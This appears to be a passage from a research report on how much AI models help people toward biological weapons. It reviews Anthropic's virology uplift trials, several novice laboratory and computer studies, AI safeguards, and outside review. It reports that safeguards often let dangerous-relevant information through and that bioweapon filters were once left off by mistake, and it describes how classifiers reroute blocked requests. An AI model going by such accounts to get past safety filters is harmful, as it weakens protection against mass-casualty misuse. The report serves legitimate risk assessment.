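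Only six teams took part, and all of them used the model. Differences in skill among the biologists or the language-model experts could have produced the same ranking. The time saved is also the graders' guess, since Anthropic describes no team that did the work without AI.

Every plan that teams using Mythos 5 produced for catastrophic scenarios had at least one critical gap. Anthropic gave most weight to two weaknesses that appeared across its human studies. The model rarely came up with approaches that experts considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes carrying out plans in which it had found flaws. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons.

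Anthropic still added safeguards without first deciding that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had done with Opus 4 in 2025. Fable 5, the version for general use, came with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research and pass blocked requests to a less capable Claude model. Vetted users could apply for access to the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic judged the risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model.

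In July, Anthropic again assumed CB-1 capabilities for Opus 5 and applied the corresponding protections. Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but did slightly worse on most measures when a task required it to learn from graded earlier attempts. Anthropic judged it less capable overall than Mythos 5 with respect to novel weapons, and therefore below CB-2. That conclusion depends partly on the human studies of Mythos 5. The virology trial's most recent benchmark as of July appears to have been the 1.8 from April.

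## What a written protocol shows about real-world risk

Someone carrying out a protocol with no critical failures would still need materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory skill, and would have to persist when experiments failed. Anthropic's graders can't assess any of that from a written protocol, a limit the company acknowledged when it set its first thresholds.

This objection applies more to absolute risk than to an uplift ratio. Suppose Claude raises someone's chance of writing a sound protocol from 10% to 20%, and a person with a sound protocol has a 5% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success then doubles from 0.5% to 1%, though it stays low because the laboratory work is difficult.

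However, the ratio carries over only if the two abilities are independent. A skilled experimenter might spot and repair a bad protocol, so a better one would add little. A model might also help during the experiments by suggesting what went wrong, which a trial that ends with a written protocol can't measure. Researchers have to test people in a laboratory to measure these effects.

### Novices in the laboratory

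*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had at most ten participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus.

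A random half of the biologists could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The others had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI-written summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate.

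Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few participants finished that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a more sensitive estimate. The estimated gain on a typical task was about 1.4×, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. This looks like a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

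The laboratory study's interval also includes the 1.97× uplift that Anthropic reported for biologists working with Opus 4.5. The two figures are hard to compare directly because the laboratory figure is based on success rates and Anthropic's is based on points, but the laboratory result doesn't show that the written trial overstates uplift.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI completed a common three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter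 of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell what either group could have done without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy, because people without AI could mostly complete it. Hong and colleagues' task was too hard. Uplift is easiest to see on a task that people usually fail without AI and can complete with it, but researchers can't easily tell beforehand which tasks those are.

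### Novices at a computer

The gains from AI look much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computational problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

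Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question.

Participants in both this study and the laboratory trial used models from around mid-2025, but the two intervals don't quite overlap. The interval for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the one for computer-based work starts at 2.63. Different people did different tasks, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the result is what we would expect if AI were much better at supplying knowledge than practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

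| Study | Participants | Models | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's virology trial, Opus 4.5 round | 21 PhD-level biologists | Opus 4.5 | Written protocol | 1.97× mean score |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several, to mid-2025 | Computer-based questions and problems | 4.16× accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several, mid-2025 | Five laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence |
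| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on the first attempt |

### From novices to PhD biologists

The virology trial is closer to the computer-based tasks than to laboratory work. However, its participants are biologists, and it isn't obvious whether they should gain more or less from a model than novices. They have less to learn from it, but they can use it better. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

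OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4 weakly supports this idea. Access to the model raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, but the gains were not statistically significant.

Biologists may already have much of the manual skill that novices lack. A reliable protocol could therefore be a larger part of what they are missing, which would make a written trial a better guide to the risk from trained people than from novices. This is speculative, since no published trial appears to have compared experienced biologists with and without AI in a laboratory.

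The models have also changed since the laboratory trial, where Opus 4 was one of those available. In Anthropic's written trial, biologists made about half as many critical failures with Mythos Preview as with Opus 4. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so there is no direct evidence of how much of that improvement would carry over to practical work. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

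### Why the trials may understate the risk

Participants in the virology trial had 16 hours, while someone trying to make a weapon could spend months on the project and learn to use a model more effectively. Participants also had no experiments to learn from, so an error that would have become obvious in the laboratory stayed in the protocol and counted as a critical failure. In the Los Alamos pilot, one of the two people with AI who failed at first succeeded on a second attempt after brief guidance from an expert.

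Good evidence shows that people don't always use models well. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, despite four hours of training in how to use such tools.

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at the one task they could analyse this way. The estimate was slightly positive but very uncertain.

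Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview without a biologist is also evidence against a large hidden effect. If the participants' poor use of the model had hidden much of its ability, the protocols it wrote alone with better tools should have been much better than theirs, but they were not. A patient person working with the model for weeks might still do better than the participants or the model alone.

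Motivation is harder to study because no ethical trial can recruit people who are determined to cause a catastrophe. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so few of them gave up, but they were working for pay on a harmless project.

#### Is practical skill a real barrier?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) object to the emphasis on practical skill. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

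The example shows that a determined person can sometimes manage difficult practical work. But it is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and it involved chemistry, not virology. In the laboratory trial, about 94% of the novices failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even though the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, so practical skill was a serious barrier, at least over that period.

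One result from the same trial does support Brent and McKelvey. Hong and colleagues had expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but far more novices than they anticipated succeeded at it without AI. Some skills that experts consider tacit may be easier to learn than they think.

### Safeguards and actual misuse

Participants in the virology trial use a helpful-only model, so the trial overstates what an attacker could get from the public version of Claude if its safeguards work.

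AI models' safeguards do not always work. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. The study began before Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so this figure is a poor guide to how well Anthropic's current classifiers work.

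A test without safeguards is less artificial than it sounds, because a company can also leave its safeguards off by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such lapse, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company searched the chats with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors.

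Some people try to misuse the public models. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) included biological misuse among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attempts alone don't show whether Claude would have brought anyone close to a working weapon.

### Secrecy and replication

Anthropic has a good reason to keep the virology rubric private, because a list of the 18 errors that ruin the procedure would also tell people what to avoid. That reason doesn't apply to the number of critical failures in each protocol, how well the graders agreed, or how Anthropic assigned people to groups. For Mythos Preview, publishing the twelve failure counts, each between 0 and 18, would show how many biologists came close to a working protocol without revealing how to write one.

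Without such details, outsiders can do little more than repeat Anthropic's averages. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI wrote that automated question-and-answer benchmarks were the only biological tests whose published results readers could clearly interpret, partly because developers usually release example questions.

Hong and colleagues also had to consider whether publication was dangerous, and consulted an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts. They still published their design, their group sizes and the registration numbers of their plans. They also disclosed that they had relaxed one success criterion after the trial ended but before they knew who had been in which group. Readers can judge that decision, but they can't judge the analysis behind Anthropic's lower failure threshold because it is unpublished.

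Another organisation could repeat the virology trial without releasing the rubric. It could recruit its own biologists, use the rubric under a confidentiality agreement and have its own experts grade the protocols. The 21 people in the Opus 4.5 round had up to 16 hours each, so together they spent at most about 340 hours on the task. The laboratory trial took more than 20,000 hours of participants' time.

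SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test, has rules for a similar problem. When it assesses a model, it keeps some tasks entirely private and gives developers only summary scores. It removes dangerous details from its public reports and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide unfavourable results. It assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release under this kind of arrangement, much of which would suit a human trial.

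### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic has allowed outsiders to examine other parts of its case for safety. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a regular public assessment of the dangers from its models. METR then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the review anticipated.

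In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The Trust did not use this power for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought the Trust should at least use it next time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI governance centre GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but cautioned that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

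SecureBio has also reported on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but outside review of biological risk is not yet routine. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, to check for some other dangers, such as those from autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no outside assessment of chemical or biological risk. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. That seems likely on the public evidence, but the evidence consists largely of judgements by a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It would be useful for a second group of experts to assess the same material without knowing Anthropic's conclusion.

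### Other developers

In its 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Outside researchers have since added evidence about other companies' models. Participants in both the laboratory trial and the computer-based study could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies, helped pay for the laboratory trial.

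These studies can't replace a developer's own tests, however. Participants could switch between models, so the results can't show how much any one model helped. A developer also needs evidence about a new model before deciding whether to release it. Hong and colleagues published their study in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 by then.
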